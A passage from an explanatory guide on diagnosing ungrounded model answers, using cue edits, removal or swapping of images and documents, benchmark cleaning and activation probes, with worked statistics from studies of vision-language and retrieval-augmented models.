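In 2018, well before current models appeared, Poliak and colleagues applied these ideas to natural language inference by training models on hypotheses without their premises. The models could still learn patterns in the datasets. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, looked for a related problem in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. The suspected cue was whether the model already considered the hypothesis true. The three models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to wrongly report an entailment when they already considered the hypothesis true. In some tests, the researchers replaced the names in a pair of sentences, so that a statement about India exporting rice became one about Sloterdijk exporting oatmeal cookies. This made it harder for a model to use remembered facts. The names affected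 the models' answers even though they didn't change whether one sentence followed from the other.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, built a set of tests called Shortcut Suite, which covers six types of cue. For three of them, they altered 3,000 ordinary sentence pairs without changing the correct labels. To test negation, they added an obvious truth containing a negative word to the hypothesis, such as "and green is not red". If the original hypothesis is true, the longer one is true as well. To test position, they added phrases such as "and red is red" five times in different places. To test style, they rewrote the premise in the language of the Bible. The table gives accuracy when the models answered without examples or instructions to reason step by step:

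| Model | Original pairs | Repeated phrases without negation | Added negation | Bible style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 67.4% | 54.3% | 70.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 56.2% | 53.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7% | 43.3% | 39.8% | 51.5% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7% | 53.9% | 52.4% | 52.7% |

Adding phrases with negative words lowered GPT-4's score by about 31 points, but adding phrases without them lowered it by 18, so much of the drop may come from adding a strange and irrelevant phrase. For Gemini-Pro, the effects of the two edits differed by only 3 points. The comparison is rough, because the "red is red" phrases appeared five times and in various places, but it shows why a control edit is useful. The kind of mistake GPT-4 made is better evidence of a negation cue. After the edit with negative words, it more often chose "contradiction", the label associated with such words.

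The other three types of cue involve sentence structure. "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" contains the words "the professor recommended the bankers", but doesn't mean that the professor recommended anyone. On pairs of this type, Gemini-Pro was right 88.6 per cent of the time when the premise entailed the hypothesis and only 48.6 per cent when it did not. LLaMA2-Chat-13B scored 99.7 and 6.0 per cent, which is close to answering "entailment" every time. Someone who tested only the first group could therefore miss the model's reliance on the cue.

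Telling the models to reason step by step helped with some cues more than others. It raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80.0 to 94.0 per cent on non-entailed pairs whose hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise, but only from 54.3 to 58.3 per cent on the pairs with added negation. The models tested are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models make the same mistakes.

### Sentence structure as a cue

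Some cues are hard to notice because they aren't particular words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, always appeared in the same sequence of parts of speech. They then tested whether the models could still complete a fact written in another subject's structure. This is a cue edit because the correct answer stays the same.

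They also changed the words within each structure. The largest instruction-trained model, with 13 billion parameters, had these accuracies:

| Version of the prompt | Structure from the same subject | Structure from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Wording from training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |

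The drop from 94 to 40 per cent suggests that the model relied on the structure. Unfamiliar structure alone is a less likely explanation, because accuracy was still 84 per cent for paraphrases within the same subject. The evidence is weaker for the smallest model, which has one billion parameters. It scored 53 per cent on those paraphrases and 42 per cent with another subject's structure, so difficulty with any new structure could explain much of its decline.

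The antonyms test the cue in the opposite way, by keeping the structure and changing the meaning. A model that understood the prompt should stop giving the original answer, but this one still gave it 93 per cent of the time. It rarely gave that answer with random words, so structure alone was not enough to produce it.

Comparing all five versions can also help separate reliance on a cue from memorisation. If a model has memorised that Paris goes with France, it should answer "France" in every version and every structure. If it has memorised one prompt, it should answer correctly only with the original wording. A model that relies on particular words should do well with the original wording and synonyms, but only in the familiar subject. A model that relies on structure should do well in that subject even with antonyms or random words. Real results may not match any one pattern, as OLMo-2's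 low score with random words shows.

The researchers ran a similar test on released models with a dataset of positive and negative messages. When they replaced words with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69 per cent with familiar structures and 36 per cent with unfamiliar ones. However, they classed a structure as familiar if the model had answered the original wording correctly and unfamiliar if it had not. A small change to a prompt that worked is more likely to work than a small change to one that failed, whatever the reason for the failure, so some of the gap comes from how they sorted the prompts. Many of the scores are also close to sixths, eighths or ninths, which suggests very small samples.

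### Cues in images

For vision-language models, the suspected cue is often an object or background that usually appears with the thing in question. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, automate the search for such cues:

1. GPT-4 proposes 32 objects or background features that often appear with a target, such as a road with a fire hydrant. Filters remove unsuitable ones, including parts of the target itself.
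2. A separate object detector ranks photographs by how clearly they show each feature.
3. The model under test sees the 50 or 100 highest-ranked and lowest-ranked photographs and answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the target is present.
4. The software subtracts the rate of "yes" answers without the feature from the rate with it, and selects the feature with the largest gap.

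It does this separately for photographs with and without the target. When the target is absent, "yes" is always wrong, so the gap has the same form as the cue effect. When the target is present, the gap measures how much the feature helps the model recognise it. Llama-3.2, for example, recognised fire hydrants 96 per cent of the time in street scenes but 83 per cent of the time in unusual places such as warehouses.

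The table gives average rates for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Qwen3.5, released in 2026, is the newest model in the comparison:

| Model | Says "yes" when the target is present: with cue / without cue | Says "yes" when the target is absent: with cue / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% / 86.4% | 6.8% / 0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% / 67.6% | 11.2% / 1.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% / 79.6% | 21.8% / 2.7% |
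| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% / 80.0% | 18.1% / 3.8% |

Differences in percentage points are easier to interpret here than ratios. On photographs from ImageNet, another large collection, the cue raised the rate at which GPT-4o-mini reported an absent object from 0.2 to 5.2 per cent. That is a 26-fold increase, but the model was still right about 95 per cent of the time.

The largest gap among many candidates tends to be exaggerated, because chance partly determines which candidate ranks first. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that the results were statistically significant. People who checked the object detector for the study agreed with it on 93 per cent of the COCO photographs sampled.

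The more serious limitation is that the two groups contain different photographs. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that such a comparison measures a correlation and doesn't establish a cause. Hydrants on streets might be larger or easier to see than those in warehouses, which could affect the results even if the model doesn't use the road as a cue. An investigator could create a matched pair by editing a single photograph, for example by replacing the road with grass in a street scene that has no hydrant. The correct answer would still be "no", but visible traces of the editing could affect the model.

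Warning a model about a cue can't replace removing it. When Hosseini and colleagues used the prompt to name the strongest cue, false reports on photographs containing the cue fell from 9.5 to 4.8 per cent for Qwen2-VL, but only from 11.0 to 10.3 per cent for Llama-3.2. If a warning makes no difference, the model may still be relying on the cue.

### Edits that change more than the cue

An edit can accidentally change the correct answer. In one test, McKenna and colleagues replaced the premise with a random one so that the hypothesis would no longer follow. When they inspected the new pairs, the hypothesis did not follow in 86.6 per cent, but it did in 9.6 per cent, and 3.8 per cent were undecided. A model that correctly reported an entailment in the 9.6 per cent would appear to be wrong. Mistakes like these could account for all of a cue effect of only a few points.

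An edit can also make the input unnatural. Hosseini and colleagues removed target objects from images by deleting the tokens that represented them. On the altered COCO images that lacked the cue, Qwen2-VL reported the missing object 15.1 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent on ordinary photographs without the object. The researchers think the altered images confused the models because the images were so unlike the training data. The cue still seemed to matter, since the rate was 35.3 per cent on altered images that included it, but the gap may be a different size on ordinary photographs.

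Sometimes the edit changes the answer's format, and the scoring software misreads the answer. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes prompts with example questions before the real one. Two cues often led the models to answer every example first, so software that read only the first line scored the wrong answer. Correcting this lowered one Gemma model's average score from 0.596 to 0.546. For one cue, a Llama model's score was 0.065 if the researchers counted these lists as no answer, but 0.539 if they excluded the lists that lacked an answer to the real question. Reading a sample of full answers to both versions of the prompt would reveal such a problem.

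Some answers change after almost any edit. Karvonen and colleagues mention stories in which small changes to the prompt turned the main character from "Sarah" into "Anna" for no apparent reason. A test is therefore more convincing if it removes the suspected cue with several different edits instead of one. In the random-number example, the error was common with names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", and rare with names that didn't, such as "multiplier" and "offset".

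### Cues that act together and cues that nobody tests

Changing one cue at a time can miss the cause if another cue is enough to produce the same answer. Anton is also a common Russian first name, so replacing only "Brelkov" may leave the model with a strong hint. Suppose another model answers "Russia" at these invented rates:

| | Surname "Brelkov" | Neutral surname |
|---|---|---|
| **First name "Anton"** | 40% | 38% |
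| **Neutral first name** | 37% | 5% |

Changing both the first name and the surname reduces the rate by 35 points, but changing the surname alone reduces it by only 2, and the first name alone by 3. An investigator who ran only the two single edits might conclude that names don't matter. Testing all four combinations reveals the combined effect, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra cue, so testing them all is practical only for cues likely to overlap.

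Removing several cues together has the opposite problem, because it can show that at least one of them matters but not which. Ravuru and Srivastava usually remove all the suspected patterns in a text at once and credit the effect to each pattern removed. Part of the effect they measure for some confirmed patterns may therefore come from other patterns. In one set of experiments on online comments, they address this with a stricter test that removes one pattern and keeps the rest.

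The cue may also lie outside the question. Karvonen and colleagues found a model that invented a file name when it needed one to use a tool. The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, told it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. The invented name was both ungrounded and cue-driven, but an investigator who edited only the user's message would not have found the cause. Candidate cues should include system instructions, earlier messages, the order of documents and the required answer format.

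A null result applies only to the cues tested, and is only as precise as the test. If 200 pairs produce five changes towards the cue and five away, the estimated effect is zero, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3 percentage points either side. With 20 pairs and one change in each direction, the estimate is also zero, but the interval extends about 14 points either side, so the cue could still have a substantial effect. Even a precise null result for the surname does not rule out the first name, the sentence structure or an instruction in the system prompt as the cause of the error.

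## Removing or replacing the evidence

A cue edit leaves the evidence in place and changes something else in the prompt. An investigator can also keep the question and withhold or replace the document or image that serves as evidence. If a model reports the same hairline fracture without the X-ray, it didn't need the X-ray to give that answer.

This doesn't quite prove that the X-ray played no part the first time. The model might recognise a fracture when it has the image and guess "fracture" from the question when it doesn't. Replacing the image with an X-ray of a healthy wrist can separate the two cases, because the model should keep reporting a fracture only if it relies on the question.

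### Four ways to change the evidence

| What the model receives | What an unchanged answer suggests | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The question alone is enough to produce the answer | Text elsewhere in the prompt may still mention an attachment |
| A blank image or page | The model answers without checking that the file has any content | A model may notice a blank but miss a plausible mix-up |
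| A wrong item of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray | The answer doesn't depend on the details of the right item | The wrong item may happen to support the same answer |
| A conflicting item, which supports a different answer | The question or the model's training outweighs the item | The new item may be harder to read than the original |

The results depend heavily on which image replaces the original. When Ahmed and colleagues put the same questions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B with unsuitable images, they recorded mirages on 73.9 per cent of black images, 37.5 per cent of wrong images from the same field and 23.7 per cent of images from another field. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a response that described what a wrong image really showed did not count as a mirage, and a black image contains nothing to describe. In models the researchers had trained to decline, wrong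 images from the same field caused the most mirages. A model that passes the test with a black image may therefore still fail with another patient's scan.

A language model scored the responses using captions of the images. On 420 responses that people also labelled, it identified about 96 per cent of the mirages, but only about 60 per cent of the responses it flagged were mirages, so the true mirage rates are probably lower. People also found responses to the wrong images hard to judge. The two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to same-field images, compared with 13 of 140 for blanks.

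As with cue edits, the investigator should compare batches of runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives an X-ray 20 times and reports a fracture 16 times and a healthy wrist 4 times. Without the image, it reports a fracture 14 times and a healthy wrist 3 times, and declines 3 times. Half the sum of the differences between the shares, known as the total variation distance, is:

½ × (|0.80 − 0.70| + |0.20 − 0.15| + |0 − 0.15|) = 0.15

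Identical distributions give 0 and distributions with no overlap give 1. A second batch with the X-ray shows how much of the 0.15 is due to chance.

Here too, each run needs a new conversation, because an earlier answer can reveal what the missing document contained. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), researchers deleted a document from a model's stored record of the conversation and then asked the model to repeat it. Qwen3-32B reconstructed the document from its own earlier answer in 26.2 per cent of cases.

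If the wrong answer disappears when the supplied item is removed, the item contributed to the error. The model may have misread the item, followed a misleading background, or accurately copied a mistake. Opening the file will often show which of these happened.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues ran the simplest version of the test, in which the model receives only the question and no image. Their test set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, on subjects ranging from chest X-rays to licence plates. The researchers gave no other instructions, except that they added "Answer based on the image" to questions that would also make sense without an image.

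GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. Every other response counted as a mirage:

mirage rate = 100% − percentage of responses that mention a missing image or express uncertainty

Leading models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the missing images more than 60 per cent of the time, on average across the categories. At a rate of 60 per cent, the margin of error is about 7 points either way for all 200 questions and about 30 points for a single category of ten, so comparisons between categories are rough. The rule for counting mirages is also broad enough to include a refusal on safety grounds that mentions neither the image nor any doubt.

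The study covered 12 models and had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in March 2026, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*. Another group has since found similar rates. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 vision-language models on 19,004 samples from ten fields, with related, unrelated, blank or noisy images, and measured mirage rates between 57.3 and 75.0 per cent.

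A detailed answer doesn't show that the model had an image to work from. When Asadi and colleagues asked for the type of tissue on a non-existent slide, GPT-5 described the filtering units of a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the branching fibres of heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro gave a count of exactly 98 people for a non-existent image of a crowd.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Normal findings were among the most common answers, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in total. These prompts contained the line "number of image attachments: 1", so the experiment represents a failed upload that the software still counts better than it represents a user forgetting to attach an image.

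Small additions to the prompt had large effects. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence raised most mirage rates to between 90 and 100 per cent. Consumer apps reported missing images more often than the programming interfaces did, until the researchers added a line about attachments. Ahmed and colleagues similarly found that telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly raised its mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 44.7 to 89.9 per cent. An investigator should therefore resend the deployed system's complete request and change only the image, because a bare question typed into a chat window may give a much more reassuring result.

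### How much accuracy remains without the images

A mirage can still contain the right answer. Asadi and colleagues measured how often this happens by running four leading models on six benchmarks with and without the images or video frames. They define a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models' average scores were between 70 and 80 per cent. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with medical benchmarks near the top.

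These scores take no account of lucky guesses. MicroVQA is a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, each with five options. Without the images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 correctly, or 43.8 per cent. With them, it scored 61.5 per cent, so its mirage score is 43.8 / 61.5 = 0.71. Random guessing would score 20 per cent either way, and subtracting that from both figures gives:

(43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20) = 23.8 / 41.5 ≈ 0.57

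GPT-5.1 thus kept a little over half of its accuracy above chance. The same correction changes its other scores by a similar amount. MedXpertQA-MM covers general medicine with five options per question, and MMMU-Pro covers academic subjects with, by the researchers' description, four:

| Benchmark | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Score after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
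| MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The correction matters most for yes-or-no questions, such as those in the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. A model that scores 70 per cent with images and 50 per cent without has a mirage score of 0.71, even though its accuracy without images is no better than guessing. Asadi and colleagues also stress that, in every test, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. On a yes-or-no benchmark this is almost inevitable, because guessing gives about 50 per cent accuracy and images can add only about 50 points more.

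The better evidence that questions can reveal their answers comes from a model that cannot process images. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

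Since the model never received an image, the wording of the questions and options must contain a lot of information about the answers. The comparison with radiologists is less meaningful, because the model was trained on the benchmark's question patterns. The result shows that these patterns exist, but not that the leading models use them.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model to guess without one. Asadi and colleagues compared this with not mentioning that the image was missing. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried when they told it they had removed the image and asked for its best guess and a reason. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. If the instruction made no difference, a split as uneven as 23 to 5 would occur only about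 once in 1,100 comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The researchers suggest that the model works in two ways. It relies on obvious clues in the text when it treats its answer as a guess, but it can also draw on hidden patterns when it answers as if it had an image.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that wording affects how well GPT-5.1 answers without an image. The added text included a notice that the image was missing, an invitation to guess and a request for a written reason, any of which could have lowered accuracy. Even a request for accuracy caused errors in Simhi and colleagues' tests, so a new instruction can cause errors without switching the model to a separate mechanism. GPT-5.1 may also have declined to answer more often, or the extra sentences may have made memorised questions harder to recognise.

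Adding the three parts of the instruction one at a time would help narrow down the cause, as would adding an irrelevant passage of the same length. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they only inferred the mechanism, which *Mirage Probes* investigates through the model's activations. Whatever the mechanism, a test for diagnosing errors shouldn't warn the model that the image is missing, because a deployed model that never received an image got no such warning.

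### Deleting questions that models answer without images

Asadi and colleagues use the same test to clean benchmarks. Their method, B-Clean, runs each candidate model without the images and deletes every question that at least one model answers correctly. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro as the candidates, it deleted 77.0 per cent of MicroVQA, 74.3 per cent of MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3 per cent of MMMU-Pro.

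Luck could account for many of these deletions. If three models guess independently and each has a one-in-five chance of being right, the probability that at least one is right is:

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

B-Clean would therefore delete about 49 per cent of a five-option benchmark, or about 58 per cent of a four-option one, even if the text contained no clues.

The models did better than chance, so the text must have helped them. It is less clear that it helped on a particular set of flawed questions. On MicroVQA, the three models answered 43.8, 44.9 and 32.1 per cent correctly without images. If a success by one model had no bearing on whether the others succeeded, B-Clean would delete:

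1 − (0.562 × 0.551 × 0.679) ≈ 0.79

The actual figure of 77.0 per cent is close to this. If some questions had been easy for every model to guess, the models' successes would have overlapped more and B-Clean would have deleted fewer questions. The result is consistent with models ruling out two or three options on most questions and then guessing among the rest. The successes overlapped more on the other two benchmarks, where B-Clean would have deleted about 82 and 85 per cent of questions if the successes had been independent.

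The questions that remain are not representative of the original set. With images, GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent after the cleaning, or 37 of the remaining 240 questions. Random guessing would get 48 right on average, and usually between 36 and 60. The model may be unable to read many of these images, but the cleaning also lowers its score regardless of how well it reads them. B-Clean deletes every question where the text led GPT-5.1 to the right answer and keeps those where the text led it to a wrong one. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise against treating the new scores as absolute measures and use them only to compare the candidates.

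Repetition would remove most of the luck. A researcher could ask a model each question ten times without the image, shuffling the options each time, and delete the question only if the model answers correctly at least six times. A random guesser would pass that threshold on about 0.6 per cent of five-option questions. The same procedure can test whether a particular question gives away its answer.

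### Withholding and swapping documents

Many deployed systems search a collection of documents and add what they find to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The equivalent of removing an image is a closed-book test, in which the model receives only the question. If the model is right without the documents and wrong with them, the documents or the way it used them are the likely cause. If it gives the same wrong answer both times, the investigator should look for a cue in the question or a falsehood learned in training.

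How much the test reveals about a right answer depends on what the model can answer without the document. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports closed-book accuracy for four openly available models. Accuracy was only 24 to 39 per cent on KILT-NQ and SQuAD, whose questions depend heavily on a supplied passage, but about 69 to 93 per cent on CounterFact and NQ-Swap, whose questions are about well-known facts. On questions about well-known facts, a model will often still answer correctly after the document is removed. Documents can make more difference on health questions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), adding a single helpful document clearly raised the share of answers that matched the reference.

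Instructions can hide what a model knows. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested a small system built on Llama 3.1 8B, with an instruction to answer only from the supplied passages or else reply "Not enough information". The results came from 147 runs of each version, based on 37 different questions:

| What the model received | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| The passages found by the search | 77.6% | 12.2% |
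| Three true but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |
| No passages, and permission to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |

The third row shows that the model had most of the facts and was following the instruction. A tester who tried only the irrelevant passages might conclude that it lacked them. On a question about the team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered correctly without passages but declined to answer with them because the search had missed the relevant text.

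Instructions also affect what happens when a document conflicts with the model's knowledge. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, edited one statement in a passage so that it supported a particular wrong answer. They counted how often 15 systems adopted that answer, using only questions that each system had answered correctly closed-book. One instruction allowed the system to prefer its own knowledge. The other told it to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. These are averages over three positions of the edited statement, on trivia questions:

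| System | False answers adopted when it may use its own knowledge | False answers adopted when it must trust the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.0% | 38.3% |
| Search-R1, a system trained to search | 41.3% | 49.6% |

Each system knew different answers, so the rows cover different questions and don't give an exact ranking. The difference between the columns is more reliable. It appeared for every system, and when Zhou and colleagues averaged it over systems and positions, it was between 10.9 and 13.5 points on three sets of questions.

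Even under the stricter instruction, GPT-5.6 avoided the false answer about 80% of the time. A model that keeps its answer when a document contradicts it may therefore have read the document and rejected it. Moving the conflicting statement may also change the outcome, since on average the systems adopted the false answer most often when it appeared near the end of the passage.

An edit can fail without anyone noticing. Fasolino withdrew several claims from an earlier version of his study after finding that the baseline, which was meant to have no altered passages, always contained one. The formula for the number of alterations could never give zero. In the new version, he logged every edit. When the software tried to change a number in all three passages, it succeeded in only 6 per cent of cases. It usually failed because a passage contained no number to change.

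He also ran a control with two identical prompts. The answers matched word for word in 88.4 per cent of runs, and the prompts produced 115 and 114 correct answers. When the passages contained errors, the model answered far fewer questions correctly, often because it declined to answer. With three altered passages, 72.0 per cent of previously correct answers became incorrect, but only 15.2 per cent of all answers contained a false value from the passages. In more than half of the answers that repeated a false value, the model also declined to commit to it. An investigator should therefore count refusals and copied errors separately.

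### Asking for a value that the document lacks

A subtler version of the test keeps the document and removes only the answer to the question. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) did this with synthetic documents about finance, law, medicine, news and technology. They replaced one value in each document with "[REDACTED]" and asked for that value. For 259 of the documents, they also asked the same question with the value restored.

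The restored version is needed as a control because, without it, a model that declined every question would get a perfect score. Across 14 models, the researchers could score 3,624 pairs of responses. The models declined or qualified their answers in 96.6 per cent of cases when the value was missing, and answered correctly in 99.2 per cent when it was present. They did both in 95.8 per cent of pairs.

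These figures probably make the task look easier than it is in deployment. "[REDACTED]" marks the gap, while a form with an omitted dose or a search that returns the wrong page usually contains no such marker. The 259 pairs also seem to have been easier than the full set of 750 documents. For these questions, the study's overall score gives 75 per cent of its weight to declining or qualifying an answer, and the models averaged 0.679, so they can have declined or qualified their answers on at most about 91 per cent of the full set.

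The study classified responses with a fixed set of rules, which introduced errors. In a sample of 560 responses from the whole study, which also covered invented names, recent events and obscure facts, the rules underestimated by about 14 points how often models declined or qualified an answer. This would make the models look less careful than they were.

A model that is cautious about missing values in a document may not be cautious elsewhere. Şenol and colleagues ranked Nova Pro first on the redacted documents but tenth of 14 on questions about invented people, places and works. Claude Sonnet 4 came eleventh on the documents and first on the questions. Someone diagnosing a document-based system should test it directly on missing values.

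### Finding what the model used instead

If a model gives an answer without the evidence, something else was enough to produce it, such as a cue in the text, a memorised answer, general knowledge or luck. Removing the evidence doesn't show which one it was, so the tester then has to edit the cue and check whether the answer changes.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Readiness* how the two tests work together. They selected 175 five-option medical questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3 per cent with the images and 37.7 per cent without them, well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4o usually declined to answer without the images, so its low score of 3.4 per cent was a good sign.

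The researchers then removed the images and replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, keeping the correct option. When they replaced all four wrong options, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20.0 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. With the images, the same change raised its accuracy from 66.3 to 90.9 per cent, because a model that can see the picture can easily rule out irrelevant options. The original wrong options had therefore helped GPT-5 find the right answer when it had no image.

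Shuffling the options had a smaller effect, lowering GPT-5's accuracy without images from 37.7 to 32.0 per cent. That is a difference of only ten questions and could be due to chance. Asadi and colleagues found that the benchmark's name was another cue. Adding it to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both benchmarks they tried, which suggests that the model had learned something about how those benchmarks work.

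Gu and colleagues also tested conflicting evidence by replacing the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent, and they attribute the drop to associations between images and answers that the model had learned in training. However, they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. Accuracy also doesn't show how many of the new errors repeated the model's original answer. An investigator should count these repeats separately, because a model that ignores the new image should keep its original choice, while one that misreads it can choose any option.

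In the missing X-ray case, the first place to look for a cue is the question. One Phantom-0 question is what type of fracture is visible, which implies that there is one. The investigator could instead ask whether the X-ray shows anything abnormal, still without attaching it. If the model reports a fracture under every wording, that may be its default answer for X-rays, and the investigator would need to make further edits to find out whether some other part of the prompt is responsible.

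## Looking for the cause in the model's internal activity

If a model reports a fracture on a missing X-ray under every wording, its answers may reveal nothing more about the cause, because two different processes could produce the same text. The model might go directly from the word "wrist" to a common injury, or it might first produce internal activity like that caused by a real X-ray and then describe it. Someone who can read and change the model's activations may be able to tell which process occurred.

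These tests require access to a model's weights, so outsiders can usually run them only on models with public weights, such as Gemma, Llama or Qwen. An open model can stand in for a closed one, but it may not go wrong in the same way.

### Probes and interventions

To build a probe, a researcher collects many answers already labelled as grounded or ungrounded, records the activations behind each one, and fits a classifier. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates:

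p(ungrounded) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe predicts the labels of new answers well, the activations contain information that correlates with the label.

The correlation may be unrelated to the cause. If most of the ungrounded answers are about radiology, the probe can score well by detecting the subject, in which case it has also learned a shortcut. Even a probe that does detect missing evidence doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers.

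In an intervention, a researcher changes the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes. Ablation removes the output of one component, steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations, and activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Suppose a model answers "Russia" for Anton Brelkov but "unknown" for a man with a neutral surname. A researcher can rerun the neutral prompt, replacing the activations at the surname with those from the Brelkov run. If the answer becomes "Russia", the copied activations were enough to produce it.

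Researchers usually measure the effect with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. With the gap defined as the score for "Russia" minus the score for "unknown", the share of the effect that patching restores is:

(gap after patching − gap with the neutral surname) / (gap with "Brelkov" − gap with the neutral surname)

If the gap is 4 for Brelkov, −1 for the neutral surname and 3 after patching, the share is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

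Interventions can also give misleading results. A large change can put the network into a state that no ordinary prompt produces, so researchers should compare it with a random change of the same size. Even a successful intervention shows only that the activations can affect the answer, and other parts of the network may matter just as much.

### Two proposed kinds of mirage

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues propose that there are two kinds of mirage. In a textual-bias mirage, the model answers from patterns in the question and ignores anything visual. In a spurious-image mirage, the model's internal activity represents visual content that nobody supplied, and the model bases its answer on that content. If they are right, rewriting questions to contain fewer clues to the answer should reduce textual-bias mirages but may not affect spurious-image mirages.

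They looked for evidence in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, at times when the models did have an image. Since the output can't show whether a model used its image, they compared each response with the one the model gave without the image, and labelled it by this rule:

- **Mirage-like:** both responses give the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the words they contain, where 1 means the closest match).
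- **Non-mirage-like:** without the image, the model expresses uncertainty because the image is missing or states that it can't answer.
- **Ambiguous:** the model answers confidently both times, but the answer or the wording changes. The researchers left these cases out.

The rule reflects what the model does without an image, which is only a rough guide to what it does with one. For example, a model might correctly read a chest X-ray as showing no pneumonia and also guess "no pneumonia" when the X-ray is missing. The rule would label the correct reading mirage-like. The researchers also tried two other rules and rejected them because the probes did worse with them, so their choice of rule favours the probes.

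To stop the probes from relying on a question's subject, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write four paraphrases of each question. When the five versions of a question produced both mirage-like and non-mirage-like responses, the researchers paired one of each. Both responses in a pair therefore concern the same image and nearly the same question.

They then trained four types of probe and, as a baseline, a simple classifier that used only the words in the response. The table gives the results for Qwen after training on matched pairs. The probes used the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of the network adds its output. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

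| What the classifier uses | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the response (baseline) | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |
| Activations, with a linear probe | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Activations, with a two-layer network | 72.4% | 59.6% | 57.4% |
| Activations from all layers joined together, with a linear probe | 67.4% | 53.4% | 50.6% |
| Activations with the image minus activations without it, with a linear probe | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

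The linear probe beat the baseline by 13 points on VQA-RAD, which suggests that the activations contain information the words don't. On MMMU-Pro the difference was only 3 points. The test sets had at most 100 responses, so a single score could be off by about 10 points. Averaging over repeated tests helps only partly if they share questions. Ben-Levi and colleagues report that the linear probe beat the baseline everywhere, but one of their MedXpertQA results contradicts this. A probe on another part of Ovis scored 63.3 per cent, and the baseline scored 66.7.

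When the researchers trained on all the labelled responses without matching them, the baseline predicted Qwen's labels from the words alone with 77 to 82 per cent accuracy, compared with 61 to 65 per cent for the linear probe. A probe that does well on such data may therefore be detecting little more than phrases visible in the text.

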